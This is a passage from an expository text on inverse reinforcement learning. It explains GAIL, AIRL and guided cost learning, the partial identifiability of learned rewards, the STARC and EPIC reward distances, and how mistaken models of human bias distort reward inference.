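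Ziebart and colleagues avoided listing every path by working backward from the end of the trip, so that the calculation for each road segment used only the results for the segments it led to. This method requires a list of all states and a model of how actions lead from one to another. For a robot arm with seven joints, dividing each joint's angle and speed into just ten levels gives 10¹⁴ states. The robot may also have no reliable model of what happens when its hand pushes a cup or a plate. The program has to estimate Z again whenever it changes the reward.

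The method in the University of Washington slides reduces the arm's movements to paths on a finite graph, applies maximum entropy IRL there, and then improves the resulting path with a local search. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, kept the continuous movements and estimated Z from a sample of M rollouts:

Z ≈ (1/M) × the sum of exp(reward of rollout j) / q(rollout j)

The value q is the probability that the sampling policy produces that rollout. Dividing by q corrects for the policy producing some rollouts more often than others. Suppose a policy passes over the laptop nine times in ten, and the rewards are −1.10 for passing over and 0 for going around. The true Z is about 0.33 + 1 = 1.33. Ten rollouts with the expected nine-to-one split give this value, because the single rollout around the laptop is weighted by ten. The estimate is poor when the samples miss the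 paths that contribute most to Z. If all ten rollouts pass over the laptop, it falls to 0.37.

Guided cost learning therefore improves the sampling policy while it learns the reward. The robot performs some rollouts, and the program adds them to its collection and adjusts the reward so that the demonstrations score higher relative to the sampled rollouts. It then trains the policy a little further on the new reward, so that the next rollouts come from regions where that reward is high. Finn and colleagues use a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed, and compute it with a neural network.

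They tested the method on a PR2 research robot after people had guided its arm through each task 25 to 30 times. In one task, the robot had to place a plate gently in a particular slot of a dish rack. The team's hand-written cost for this task had produced fast, aggressive movements that cracked a plate during learning. With a learned cost, the robot succeeded in every trial, and the team could reuse that cost to train policies for other slots. An earlier sampling method, relative entropy IRL, never succeeded.

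The other task was to pour almonds into a cup that the robot had to locate with its camera. The policy learned alongside the cost function succeeded in 84.7% of trials. When the team trained a new policy on the same cost function, success fell to 34%. The cost function was useful only near the movements the robot had already tried, so the first policy's high success rate did not show that the program had learned the purpose of pouring. Finn and colleagues note that an engineer can still keep the policy and discard the cost function.

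Using a neural network meant that nobody had to design features for the cost, but human assumptions remained. The team added a penalty that pushed the cost to fall steadily during each demonstration, which suits reaching a target better than a task such as stirring. An attempt to learn a cost directly from camera pixels failed because too many different costs fit the demonstrations. An engineer also can't tell what the cost penalizes by reading the network's weights, as one could with the taxi drivers' 22 weights.

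### Using a classifier

An engineer who only wants a robot to imitate someone may not need to end up with a reward. Ho and Ermon (2016) based their method, GAIL, on this observation in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. They proved that if the choice of cost function were unrestricted, maximum entropy IRL followed by reinforcement learning would give a policy that visits each state and takes each action there as often as the demonstrator does. They therefore designed GAIL to match those frequencies directly.

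GAIL trains a policy network against a *discriminator*, a classifier network that estimates the probability D that a given state and action came from the policy rather than the demonstrator. The survey *Imitation Learning* (2021) describes a loop in which the program collects rollouts from the policy, updates the discriminator to tell them apart from the demonstrations, and then updates the policy with log D as its cost. The policy improves by becoming harder to distinguish from the demonstrator. The discriminator only compares samples, so the program never has to compute Z.

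In the laptop example, suppose the policy takes each route half the time. With equal amounts of data from the policy and the demonstrator, the best possible discriminator gives D = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 0.67 for passing over and 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.75) = 0.4 for going around. Going around has the lower cost, so the policy does it more often. Once it goes around 75% of the time, D is 0.5 for both routes, and a new robot trained on the discriminator's output would learn nothing about laptops. GAIL is therefore a way of obtaining a policy. In simulated movement tasks, it performed much better than the methods Ho and Ermon compared it with.

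Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the discriminator so that a reward would survive the contest. Their method, AIRL, defines D as the probability that an action came from the demonstrator, and gives it this form:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π)

Here π is the probability the current policy assigns to the action, which the program already has, and f is the part it learns. The training loop is much like GAIL's. The program collects rollouts, trains the discriminator to separate them from the demonstrations, and trains the policy on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π.

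When the policy matches the person with the coffee, D is again 0.5 for both routes, which requires exp(f) to equal π. This means f is ln 0.75 = −0.29 for going around and ln 0.25 = −1.39 for passing over. The difference is 1.10, the same ln 3 that came from counting the trials. So f keeps the information that GAIL's discriminator loses at the end of training.

In longer tasks, f also reflects the physics of the place where the robot trained, because it scores each action by how well things turn out afterwards. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into a reward term g and a shaping term of the kind in Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem:

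f = g + γh(s′) − h(s)

The program learns both g and h, and the engineer then keeps g. To make g usable in other environments, Fu and colleagues let it depend only on the state. They prove that this recovers the true reward up to a constant under certain conditions, one of which is that the true reward also depends only on the state. In their simulations, AIRL imitated about as well as GAIL and did far better when the team changed the environment and trained again. The demonstrations came from policies that the team had trained on a known reward, not from people, so the demonstrators fit the method's assumptions unusually well.

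### What engineers use IRL for

A robot that will repeat one task in one place needs only a policy, which either GAIL or guided cost learning can provide. Ho and Ermon point out that even here IRL has an advantage over behavioural cloning. A cloned policy makes small errors that take it into unfamiliar states, where it makes larger ones, unless it is trained on a lot of data. IRL avoids this build-up of errors because it compares whole trajectories.

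A reward becomes more useful when the task changes. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli use IRL to transfer an expert's behaviour to new environments or to add constraints the expert did not face. In the coffee example, the change might be a different table or a limit on how high the arm may lift the cup. As with the door that moved half a metre, rewards that fit the old setting equally well may lead to different behaviour in the new one.

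IRL can also be one component of a larger system. Sermanet and colleagues used a simplified version to get rewards from their videos of door opening and pouring. ELEMENTAL, a 2025 system, divides the work much as Abbeel and Ng did, except that a vision-language model chooses the features instead of a person.

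## Why many rewards explain the same behaviour

Four trips with a coffee cup are weak evidence of anyone's preferences. More trips would help, but some ambiguity in the inferred reward would remain even if the program had unlimited data and its behavioural model were exactly right. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that a program that watches a noisy demonstrator for long enough can learn, by counting, how often the person takes each action in each state and where each action leads. If several rewards still fit equally well, the reward is only *partially identifiable*.

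### Rewards that fit almost anything

If the program assumes only that the demonstrator behaves optimally, a reward of zero everywhere fits every possible demonstration, because it makes every policy optimal. Another reward gives 1 for the demonstrator's action in each state and 0 for any other action. It reproduces the behaviour, but it favours each action for its own sake rather than for what the action achieves.

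A stronger model of the demonstrator's behaviour rules out the zero reward. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) consider a demonstrator who takes every optimal action at least some of the time. If this person never passes over the laptop, passing over it must be worse than going around, so the two routes cannot both be worth zero. Assuming that the demonstrator chooses noisily, taking better actions more often, also rules out the zero reward. A person who goes around the laptop three times in four cannot value the routes equally, because with equal rewards they would go around it half the time.

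The other candidate reward is harder to rule out. Even if the demonstrator is noisy, the program can give each action a reward equal to the logarithm of how often the person takes it, and this reward fits the demonstrations perfectly.

### Changes that the data cannot reveal

Skalse and colleagues worked out which changes to a reward leave each kind of data the same. *Potential-based shaping* adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step and does not change the ranking of policies.

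*Redistribution over next states* changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but keeps the action's average reward the same. Suppose a push opens a stiff door 80% of the time. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure averages 0.8, and so does a reward of 0 for success and 4 for failure. Outcomes that never happen don't affect the average, so their rewards can be anything.

*Positive rescaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number.

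An *optimality-preserving change* keeps only the identity of the best actions. Choose any number Ψ(s) for each state to serve as the new best achievable return. Then choose new rewards R₂ so that, for every state s and action a,

E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

where S′ is the next state, and the two sides are equal exactly when a was already optimal. Every other action falls short by as much or as little as one likes. Shaping, redistribution and rescaling are all special cases.

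The table gives the results of Skalse and colleagues. "Optimal" means that the demonstrator takes every optimal action some of the time. In a noisy comparison, a person watches two rollouts and picks the one with the higher return more reliably when the returns are further apart.

| Change to the reward | Optimal demonstrator | Noisy demonstrator | Noisy comparisons of whole rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
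| Potential-based shaping | undetectable | undetectable | undetectable if all starting states have the same potential |
| Redistribution over next states | undetectable | undetectable | detectable, except for outcomes that never occur |
| Positive rescaling | undetectable | detectable | detectable |
| Other optimality-preserving changes | undetectable | detectable | detectable |

A noisy demonstrator therefore reveals more about the reward than a perfect one, because the frequency of a mistake shows how much reward it loses. Someone who always goes around the laptop shows only that going around is best. We could calculate the difference of 1.10 between the routes only because one trip in four went over the laptop. This figure depends on knowing how noisy the person is. If the true model multiplies rewards by 2 before turning them into probabilities, the difference is 0.55.

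For rewards that depend on the current state and action, Cao and colleagues measure the remaining gap by counting. With ten states and three actions, the reward consists of 30 numbers. The three action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so each state supplies only two independent facts, or 20 in all. That leaves ten unknowns, one for each state. They prove that one can choose any number v(s) for each state, and the reward

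f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(S′)]

will produce exactly the observed policy π. Here λ measures how noisy the demonstrator is, and v(s) turns out to be the return that the demonstrator expects from state s, including a bonus for varied behaviour. The last two terms are potential-based shaping, with −v as the potential. Watching someone act reveals nothing about v.

Comparisons can detect redistribution because people compare two particular rollouts, not averages. Anyone who prefers the recording in which the stiff door opens has ruled out the reward of 4 for failure. A judge who never makes a mistake can be less informative than a noisy one, because perfect judgements give only the order of the outcomes. Three outcomes worth 0, 1 and 10 have the same order as three worth 0, 9 and 10, but an even gamble between the best and worst averages 5, which is better than a certain middle outcome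 worth 1 and worse than one worth 9. Skalse and colleagues caution that the advantage of noisy judgements depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form, and on unlimited data.

### The same door, hinged the other way

Suppose a robot can push or pull a closed door once. In training, pushing opens the door and pulling does nothing. One candidate reward gives 1 if the door ends up open, and another gives 1 for pushing, whether or not the door opens.

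| What happens | Possible in training? | Reward for an open door | Reward for pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push, and the door opens | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Pull, and the door stays shut | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Push, and the door stays shut | no | 0 | 1 |
| Pull, and the door opens | no | 1 | 0 |

Both rewards give the same value to everything that can happen in training. For example, a policy that pushes 60% of the time earns 0.6 under either one. We therefore can't tell them apart using demonstrations on this door or comparisons between recordings of it. The ambiguity is harmless here because a robot trained on either reward learns to push, which opens the door.

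When the robot meets a door that opens by pulling, only the last two rows of the table are possible. The reward for an open door favours pulling, while the reward for pushing favours leaning on a door that stays shut. If the designer wanted the door open, a robot trained on the pushing reward gets the maximum reward but never opens the door.

Skalse and Abate prove the general result behind this example. In a given environment, two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ only by shaping, redistribution and positive rescaling. Noisy demonstrations determine the reward up to shaping and redistribution, so they also determine the whole ranking. Optimal demonstrations determine which policies are best but usually not the order of the rest, which matters when training ends before reaching the best policy.

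Redistribution, however, keeps averages the same only for one set of physics, and shaping cancels only for one discount factor. Skalse and Abate illustrate the first problem with a robot on a slippery grid. When it steers right, it is equally likely to land directly to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward might give 1 for all three moves. Another might give −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If both rewards have their signs reversed for moves to the left, they are equivalent on the slippery floor. On a dry floor, where the robot always goes straight, the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left.

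The change in physics can be tiny. Suppose pulling opens the training door one time in a hundred and the new door two times in a hundred. A reward of 1 for pushing and 0 for pulling is equivalent in training to a reward of 1 for pushing, 198 for a pull that opens the door and −2 for a pull that fails, because pulling still averages 0.01 × 198 − 0.99 × 2 = 0. On the new door, pulling averages 0.02 × 198 − 0.98 × 2 = 2 under the second reward, more than the 1 for pushing, so the robot pulls and fails 98% of the time. Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in the physics, however small, the rewards that fit the old behaviour include some that disagree about as completely as two rewards can.

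They prove the same for a change in the discount factor, provided that the robot's actions affect what happens next. Suppose a robot can go straight to its destination or stop at a charging point on the way. Add 90 to the reward for reaching the charging point and subtract 100 from the reward for the next leg. With a discount factor of 0.9, these changes add 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0 to the return. With a factor of 0.8, they add 90 − 80 = 10, which may be enough to make the robot take the detour.

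These worst-case theorems rule out a guarantee that a learned reward will work in a new place, but they do not show that a typical one will fail there. Skalse and Abate note that if the true reward is probably simple, a program that looks for simple rewards has a better chance of finding something close to it. Such a program would presumably discard the reward with the 198 in it. But simplicity would not help it choose between a reward for opening the door and one for pushing it, since both are about as simple as a reward can be.

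Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure how much is lost by choosing the wrong reward, for each use of the reward. They call the set of rewards that fit the data the *feasible set*. For a robot that has to plan in a new environment, the loss is the best return possible there under the true reward, minus the return the robot's policy earns. On the training door, picking the wrong reward from the feasible set causes no loss. On the pull door, it causes a loss of 1, the largest possible there. According to Lazzati and Metelli, most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from the set and don't estimate this loss. They propose planning for the worst reward in the set instead.

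### Watching people in more than one setting

The obvious way to narrow down the reward is to watch the same person in two environments, such as at two different doors. Cao and colleagues prove that a noisy demonstrator's behaviour in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to an added constant. Behaviour under two different discount factors in one environment is also enough, if the environment's dynamics meet a certain condition. The proof covers rewards that depend on the current state and action, so the reward for an open door has to arrive one step after the door opens.

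Imagine a person who works a swing door over and over. Pushing always leaves it open and pulling always leaves it shut. Perhaps the person earns 1 at every step that begins with the door open. Perhaps the person earns 0.9 for every push. With a discount factor of 0.9, an open door at the next step is worth 0.9 now, exactly as much as the push. The two rewards differ by potential-based shaping, with a potential of 1 for an open door and 0 for a shut one. If the noise level λ is 1, they predict the following behaviour:

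| Setting | Pushes if the open door pays | Pushes if pushing pays |
|---|---|---|
| Training door, discount factor 0.9 | 71% | 71% |
| Training door, discount factor 0.5 | 62% | 71% |
| Door that works the other way, discount factor 0.9 | 29% | 71% |

A less patient person cares less about the state of the door a moment from now, but just as much about the immediate reward for pushing. Changing the discount factor therefore separates immediate rewards from future ones, and reversing the door separates them more sharply. Cao and colleagues describe this separation as the fundamental challenge of IRL.

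Cao and colleagues' condition for two environments is difficult to check in practice. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a calculation. For each action a, take the tables of transition probabilities in the two settings, T₁ and T₂, and write these two blocks side by side:

I − γ₁T₁   I − γ₂T₂

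The results for all the actions can be stacked into one matrix. The rank of this matrix is the size of the largest set of columns in which none is a linear combination of the others. If there are n states, the program can recover the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1. The swing door has two states, so the rank has to be 3. The rank is 2 when two demonstrators use the same door and have the same discount factor, and 3 when there is one demonstrator at each door.

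The calculation needs the transition probabilities, which have to be estimated for a real robot. Rolland and colleagues warn that small estimation errors can change the rank, so they derive a separate condition for estimated probabilities. The theorem also requires that both experts have the same reward and differ only in patience or surroundings, but two human experts may want different things.

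Some ambiguity remains no matter how many experts the robot learns from. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any environment with an *exogenous variable*, one that changes over time but that neither the person's actions nor anything else in the state affects. If the weather is such a variable, a reward for sunshine adds the same amount to every option the person has, so their choices do not reveal it. This does no harm as long as the robot cannot affect the variable either. But if the demonstrators could not change the temperature of the room they worked in, their behaviour does not show what temperature they like, and a robot that can adjust the thermostat would need to know.

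An experimenter who can choose the environments for demonstrations can identify the reward more precisely than one who has to use whatever demonstrations are available. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes an algorithm that can select any environment for the demonstrator to act in. The number of environments needed to estimate a reward over d states to within an error of ε grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, so doubling the number of states adds only a fixed number of environments. The paper also gives a method for the more realistic case where only certain environments are available. Changing the physics is easy in a simulator, but somebody still has to demonstrate the task in each version.

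### Restricting what a reward can depend on

The designer can also rule out some rewards in advance, as AIRL does by letting the reward depend only on the state. In the swing door example, this excludes the reward for pushing, because pushing is an action, and leaves the reward for an open door.

Requiring the reward to depend on the state alone can rule out any shaping that does more than add a constant. For a shaped reward to meet this requirement, the term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) must have the same average whichever action the person takes. On the swing door, pushing leads to "open" and pulling leads to "shut", so the two states must have the same potential, and shaping can then only add a constant. In a larger environment, the actions have to lead to sufficiently different states. If there are n states, the differences between the actions' transition tables, stacked together, must have rank n −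 1. Rolland and colleagues observe that one demonstrator with a state-only reward needs the same condition as two demonstrators who share an environment but have different discount factors.

Many rewards do not meet AIRL's condition that the true reward depend only on the state. The reward for Gu's arm penalized joint velocity, which is an action. A designer testing how the door's push plate wears would also need a reward that depends on actions, because they want the pushes themselves. A state-only method would explain the demonstrations perfectly with a reward for open doors, and the mistake would not show in the data.

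Letting the reward depend only on the state and the action is a weaker restriction. As Skalse and Abate point out, it rules out redistribution over next states. But it allows both rewards in the swing door example, the one for pushing and the one for an open door, and these still conflict when the door works the other way.

Rolland and colleagues show that a reward is also easier to identify when it is built from a smaller set of known features. If "door open" is on the list of features and "pushing" is not, the program cannot infer a reward for pushing. The designer has then resolved the ambiguity by choosing the list, and a bad list leads the program to infer the wrong reward with high confidence.

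### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

Subtracting one reward from another is a poor way to compare them. Doubling a reward makes a large numerical difference without changing behaviour. A tiny reward and its negative are almost identical numerically, but they rank policies in opposite orders. A useful measure must first remove differences that don't affect behaviour.

STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of measures that Skalse and Abate describe. A STARC calculation begins with a *canonicalising* step, which gives the same result for any two rewards that differ only by shaping and redistribution. One way to do this is to pick any fixed policy, work out its expected return V(s) from each state under the reward R, and replace R by

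E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

Averaging over the next state S′ removes redistribution, and the V terms cancel any shaping. Dividing the result by its overall size then removes rescaling. The last step measures the distance between the two resulting rewards. Skalse and Abate's standard version uses half the straight-line distance, which ranges from 0 to 1.

For example, suppose the robot at the training door can also kick the door open, which dents it. The designer writes a reward of 1 for any opened door, but the intended reward for a kick is only 0.5. The fixed policy chooses among the three actions at random, so canonicalising subtracts from each reward its average over those actions.

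| Action | Written reward | Intended reward | Written, standardised | Intended, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 1 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Pull | 0 | 0 | −0.82 | −0.71 |
| Kick | 1 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0 |

The distance between the last two columns, after halving, is 0.26. Kicking is as good as pushing under the written reward, so the trained robot may kick every time. It would then score 0.5 less than the best policy under the intended reward, which is half the range between the best and worst policies. If the intended reward for a kick were −1, the distance would be 0.71 and the robot could learn the worst policy.

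Skalse and Abate prove that the distance always limits this loss, which they call *regret*. Let J₁ and J₂ be the expected returns under rewards R₁ and R₂. If R₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

where d is the distance and U is a constant that does not depend on which rewards or policies one compares. The distance is therefore not itself the share of the return at risk. In the kicking example, U has to be at least 1.9. They also prove a bound in the other direction, so a large distance means that some choice between policies really would be costly. No other measure with both guarantees can differ from STARC by more than constant factors.

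All of this holds for one environment at a time. The distance between the reward for an open door and the reward for pushing is 0 on the training door and 1 on the door that opens by pulling. A small distance in the laboratory therefore does not guarantee a small distance elsewhere.

EPIC, an earlier measure that Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2020, does not use the environment's physics. Its canonicalising step removes shaping by averaging over states and actions drawn from a distribution the researcher chooses. It then compares the results by their correlation, which ignores scale. If the four outcomes in the push-and-pull table get equal weight, the two rewards have a correlation of 0 and an EPIC distance of 0.71, whichever way the door opens. EPIC therefore detects a difference that no behaviour on the training door could reveal, but it can also report a large distance between rewards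 that are equivalent in the only environment the robot will encounter. Gleave and colleagues also proved a limit on regret, though it becomes loose when the chosen distribution gives little weight to what the trained robot often does.

Both measures judge a learned reward by comparing it with the intended reward, which is not available in real tasks. An engineer can still measure the distance between two learned rewards that fit the same demonstrations. If that distance is large in the robot's new surroundings, the demonstrations may not determine what the robot should do there.

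## When the demonstrator does not act as the model assumes

A wrong model of human behaviour can lead a program to infer the wrong reward. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects the work to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. If the program assumes that the student makes only random errors, it cannot tell whether they underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. If it assumes that the student gives too much weight to immediate pleasures, it may infer that they enjoy writing late into the night, and an assistant with that reward might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

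A reward can stay ambiguous even when the behavioural model is right, but a wrong model can make the program confident in a false reward. Skalse and Abate argue that some error in the model is unavoidable, because a complete account of how preferences lead to actions would answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. Most IRL programs assume that the demonstrator acts optimally apart from some form of random error. An alternative is to assume nothing about the demonstrator and let the program learn the person's biases and reward together.

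### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an irrational person's reward cannot be inferred from observation alone. They explain a person's behaviour with a reward and a *planner*, which turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, mistakes and biases, and a behavioural model is a guess about it.

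Armstrong and Mindermann let the program know the person's entire policy, so that it can already predict every action and further observation would add nothing. Even then, every possible reward fits, because some planner turns that reward into the observed policy. Here are three such pairs for a person who always carries the coffee around the laptop:

| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies about the person |
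|---|---|---|
| Produces the observed actions whatever the reward is | 0 for everything | Wants nothing and acts by rote |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action the person takes, 0 for any other | Wants to do exactly what they do and never errs |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action the person takes, 0 for any other | Wants to avoid everything they do and always fails |

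Watching a noisy demonstrator at a second door can show whether they value pushing the door or having it open, but only if the program knows how they plan. If they could be planning in any way at all, whatever they do at the second door is also consistent with either goal.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair of planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. With another line or two, that program can apply the planner to the reward and write out the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy it produces. Each of the three pairs in the table takes only a line or two more than the policy to write out, so all three are close to the simplest possible.

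Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the pair a sensible observer would choose is longer, because it has to specify which choices were mistakes and how serious they were. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The sensible pair would have to include this effect as a bias of the right size. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that all this information makes the sensible pair more complex than the three in the table. If so, an observer who preferred simpler pairs would reject it.

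This step is the weakest, and the paper describes its arguments for it as mostly qualitative. The sensible pair may be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the person's behaviour. If people do act by planning toward goals, the pairs in the table would be slightly longer than the sensible pair, because each has to contain the policy and something extra. Similar reasoning would count against Occam's razor in physics, where someone could list every event in history as a starting condition and add laws that do nothing.

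Another pair, which is harder to dismiss, reverses the sign of the reward in the sensible pair and has the planner reverse it back before planning. This pair produces the same behaviour and its description is hardly longer, but its reward is the opposite of what the person wants. A very strict preference for short descriptions could reject it for its extra minus signs, but the length of a description also depends on the programming language, so Armstrong and Mindermann don't treat such small differences as meaningful.

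They also apply an earlier theorem to show that if a robot cannot rule out any reward, then whatever policy it follows, its regret under some reward is at least half the largest possible. For example, suppose a robot has to push or pull, and each action is worth between −1 and 1. The worst mistake loses 2 compared with the better action. Choosing at random limits the expected loss to 1, and no policy does better in the worst case.

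Armstrong and Mindermann call this "no reason for despair". People constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes and often agree, so they must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. A few modest assumptions about people, combined with enough data, might let a program infer the rest.

### Doing better than the person

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had made a related argument in 2015, in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagined a program with unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The program must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Asking the person would add no data, since the table already includes their answers. Christiano called this the easy version of the problem and considered it far from solved.

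Christiano argues that if a robot only has to match an expert, a more accurate model of the expert is always better, and a perfect one leads to perfect imitation. To do better than the expert, the robot needs to know which parts of the expert's behaviour were mistakes. He considers the behavioural model the main part of the problem because it supplies this information. Accuracy in predicting behaviour does not help to choose this model, because a model in which a habit is a mistake and one in which it is a preference can predict the same actions.

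Christiano also doubted that a person is a rational agent with some noise added. A principled account of what the human brain optimizes might well conclude that it is reproductive success, which nobody wants as a machine's goal. He accepted that simple error models work in narrow domains such as driving, but thought they probably wouldn't work for designing a city or running a company. He still considered learning goals from people a particularly promising approach to AI safety, partly because researchers could start building such systems right away.

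### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether modest assumptions are enough. They assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks, and added either that the program knows the reward for some of the tasks or that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

The simulated demonstrators moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. One demonstrator was optimal. Five had biases: one was short-sighted, one overconfident and one underconfident, and two gave too much weight to immediate rewards. Six more behaved like these but with random noise. A neural network modelled how the demonstrators planned. One method trained the network on 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards behind 1,000 others. The second method trained the network to plan like an optimal agent, then adjusted the network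 and the rewards together until they fitted 8,000 demonstrations.

The team scored each inferred reward by planning with it and measuring the true reward earned, as a share of the maximum. These are the averages over all twelve demonstrators:

| What the program assumed or learned | Share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed an optimal demonstrator | 67.0% |
| Assumed a noisily optimal demonstrator | 79.7% |
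| Learned the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learned planner and rewards together, with no such start | 2.6% |

The last row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because the data cannot distinguish a person who pursues a reward from one who avoids its opposite. The same method also predicted behaviour best. With an optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72.4% of the actions on new grids with the walls moved, compared with 63.6% for the version that started from an optimal planner. Yet its reward was almost useless, which is consistent with Christiano's argument.

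The methods that learned the demonstrator's biases planned with a neural network, which is less accurate than an exact calculation. With an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner that assumed near-optimal behaviour recovered 98.1% of the possible reward, while the two learning methods recovered 86.9% and 88.5%. The exact planner also beat both learning methods for all five biased demonstrators without noise, although its assumption about them was wrong. With a noisy version of the optimal demonstrator, the exact planner recovered only 8.7%. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximate planning outweighed the gain from learning the biases, and that robots would need an approach between learning everything and assuming everything.

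Shah and colleagues suspect that assuming an optimal demonstrator often worked in this task because a demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square shows the robot where to go and stay. Few household tasks require only finding one good location, so the assumption may work less well for them.

### How wrong a model can be

If every model is somewhat wrong, an engineer needs to know which errors matter. Skalse and Abate ask whether a slight error in the behavioural model can cause a large error in the reward. They derive conditions for how far a demonstrator may depart from each standard model before the program draws faulty conclusions. Small examples show that the effect on the reward depends heavily on the kind of error.

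Assuming the wrong noise level for the demonstrator can be harmless. In Cao and colleagues' formula, doubling the noise level doubles the values of the rewards that fit the demonstrations, which doesn't change how they rank policies. This holds only if the noise level is the same throughout the task, but people may be more careful about some things than others.

Assuming the wrong discount factor can reverse the preference a program infers. Suppose a person can leave a dirty cup on a shelf now, which is worth 1 to them, or put it in the dishwasher five steps later, which is worth 3. The person is short-sighted and acts with a discount factor of 0.7, so the dishwasher counts for only 0.7⁵ × 3 = 0.50. With a noise level of 1, they choose the shelf 62% of the time. A program that assumes a discount factor of 0.95, and takes the shelf to be worth 1, solves 0.95⁵ × x = 0.50 and gets x = 0.65.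 It therefore infers that the person would prefer the shelf even if the dishwasher were just as close.

People's choices may not fit any single discount factor. Shah and colleagues give the usual example of someone who prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but a month later takes $100 immediately over $110 the next day. No fixed discount factor produces both choices. Skalse and Abate point to a large body of behavioural research that favours *hyperbolic* discounting, which can produce such reversals.

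An error about the physics can be worse still. Suppose a person likes a swing door to be open and usually pushes it, because pushing leaves it open. If the program's model says that pushing leaves the door shut, and the program looks for a reward that depends only on the state, it will infer that the person likes the door shut. A robot that trains on this reward with the real door will learn to keep it shut. The model can also be wrong about which options the person had. If a lamp that is missing from the model blocks the way around the laptop, the program may infer that the person likes carrying coffee over electronics. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues (2020) showing that errors about the available options can sometimes be catastrophic.

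Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured the effect of many such errors. They started from the equation that an optimal planner satisfies,

V(s) = maxₐ E[r + γV(s′)]

which sets the value of a state to the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. They then changed one part of the equation at a time:

| Part changed | Resulting bias |
|---|---|
| Choice of the best action | Takes better actions more often, but not always |
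| Probabilities of outcomes | Is optimistic or pessimistic, or overestimates their control over chance events |
| Reward | Feels losses more strongly than gains, and large amounts less than in proportion |
| Sum of present and future reward | Cares about the best moment, not the total |
| Discounting | Looks only a few steps ahead, or is too impatient |

The team simulated people with each bias in 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible rewards. A program calculated the exact probability of each possible reward from up to 30 steps of behaviour.

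When the program knew the bias, a biased person often revealed more about their reward than a rational one. This happened for at least one strength of every type of bias except the distorted view of gains and losses. A bias can help because it may make people act differently under rewards that would all lead a rational person to do the same thing. One driving simulation used four possible rewards, which differed in how much they valued speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars under all four, but a driver who planned three or five steps ahead overtook by going off the road if the reward valued speed enough.

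The team scored the program by its log loss, which is lower when the program gives more probability to the true reward. An even guess among the four rewards scores 1.386 (ln 4). Watching the driver who looked seven steps ahead lowered the loss only to 1.383, while watching the driver who looked three steps ahead lowered it to 0.690, about as good as narrowing the four candidates to two.

These gains depend on knowing something about the person's bias. When the program treated a biased person as merely noisy, it could do worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations and kept its initial guess. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they don't plan far enough ahead to consider a larger, more distant one. A program that assumes noisy rationality infers that the distant reward can't be much better than the near one. The program did not need to know the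 bias exactly. In many cases, it beat the noisy model when it assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength, and mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another was also better than ignoring short-sightedness.

Chan and colleagues used simulated people because nobody can check an inferred reward against a real person's actual reward. Real people also combine several biases, some of which researchers may not have discovered. The findings therefore support modelling biases, but engineers still have to work out which biases a particular demonstrator has.

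### Indifference or inattention

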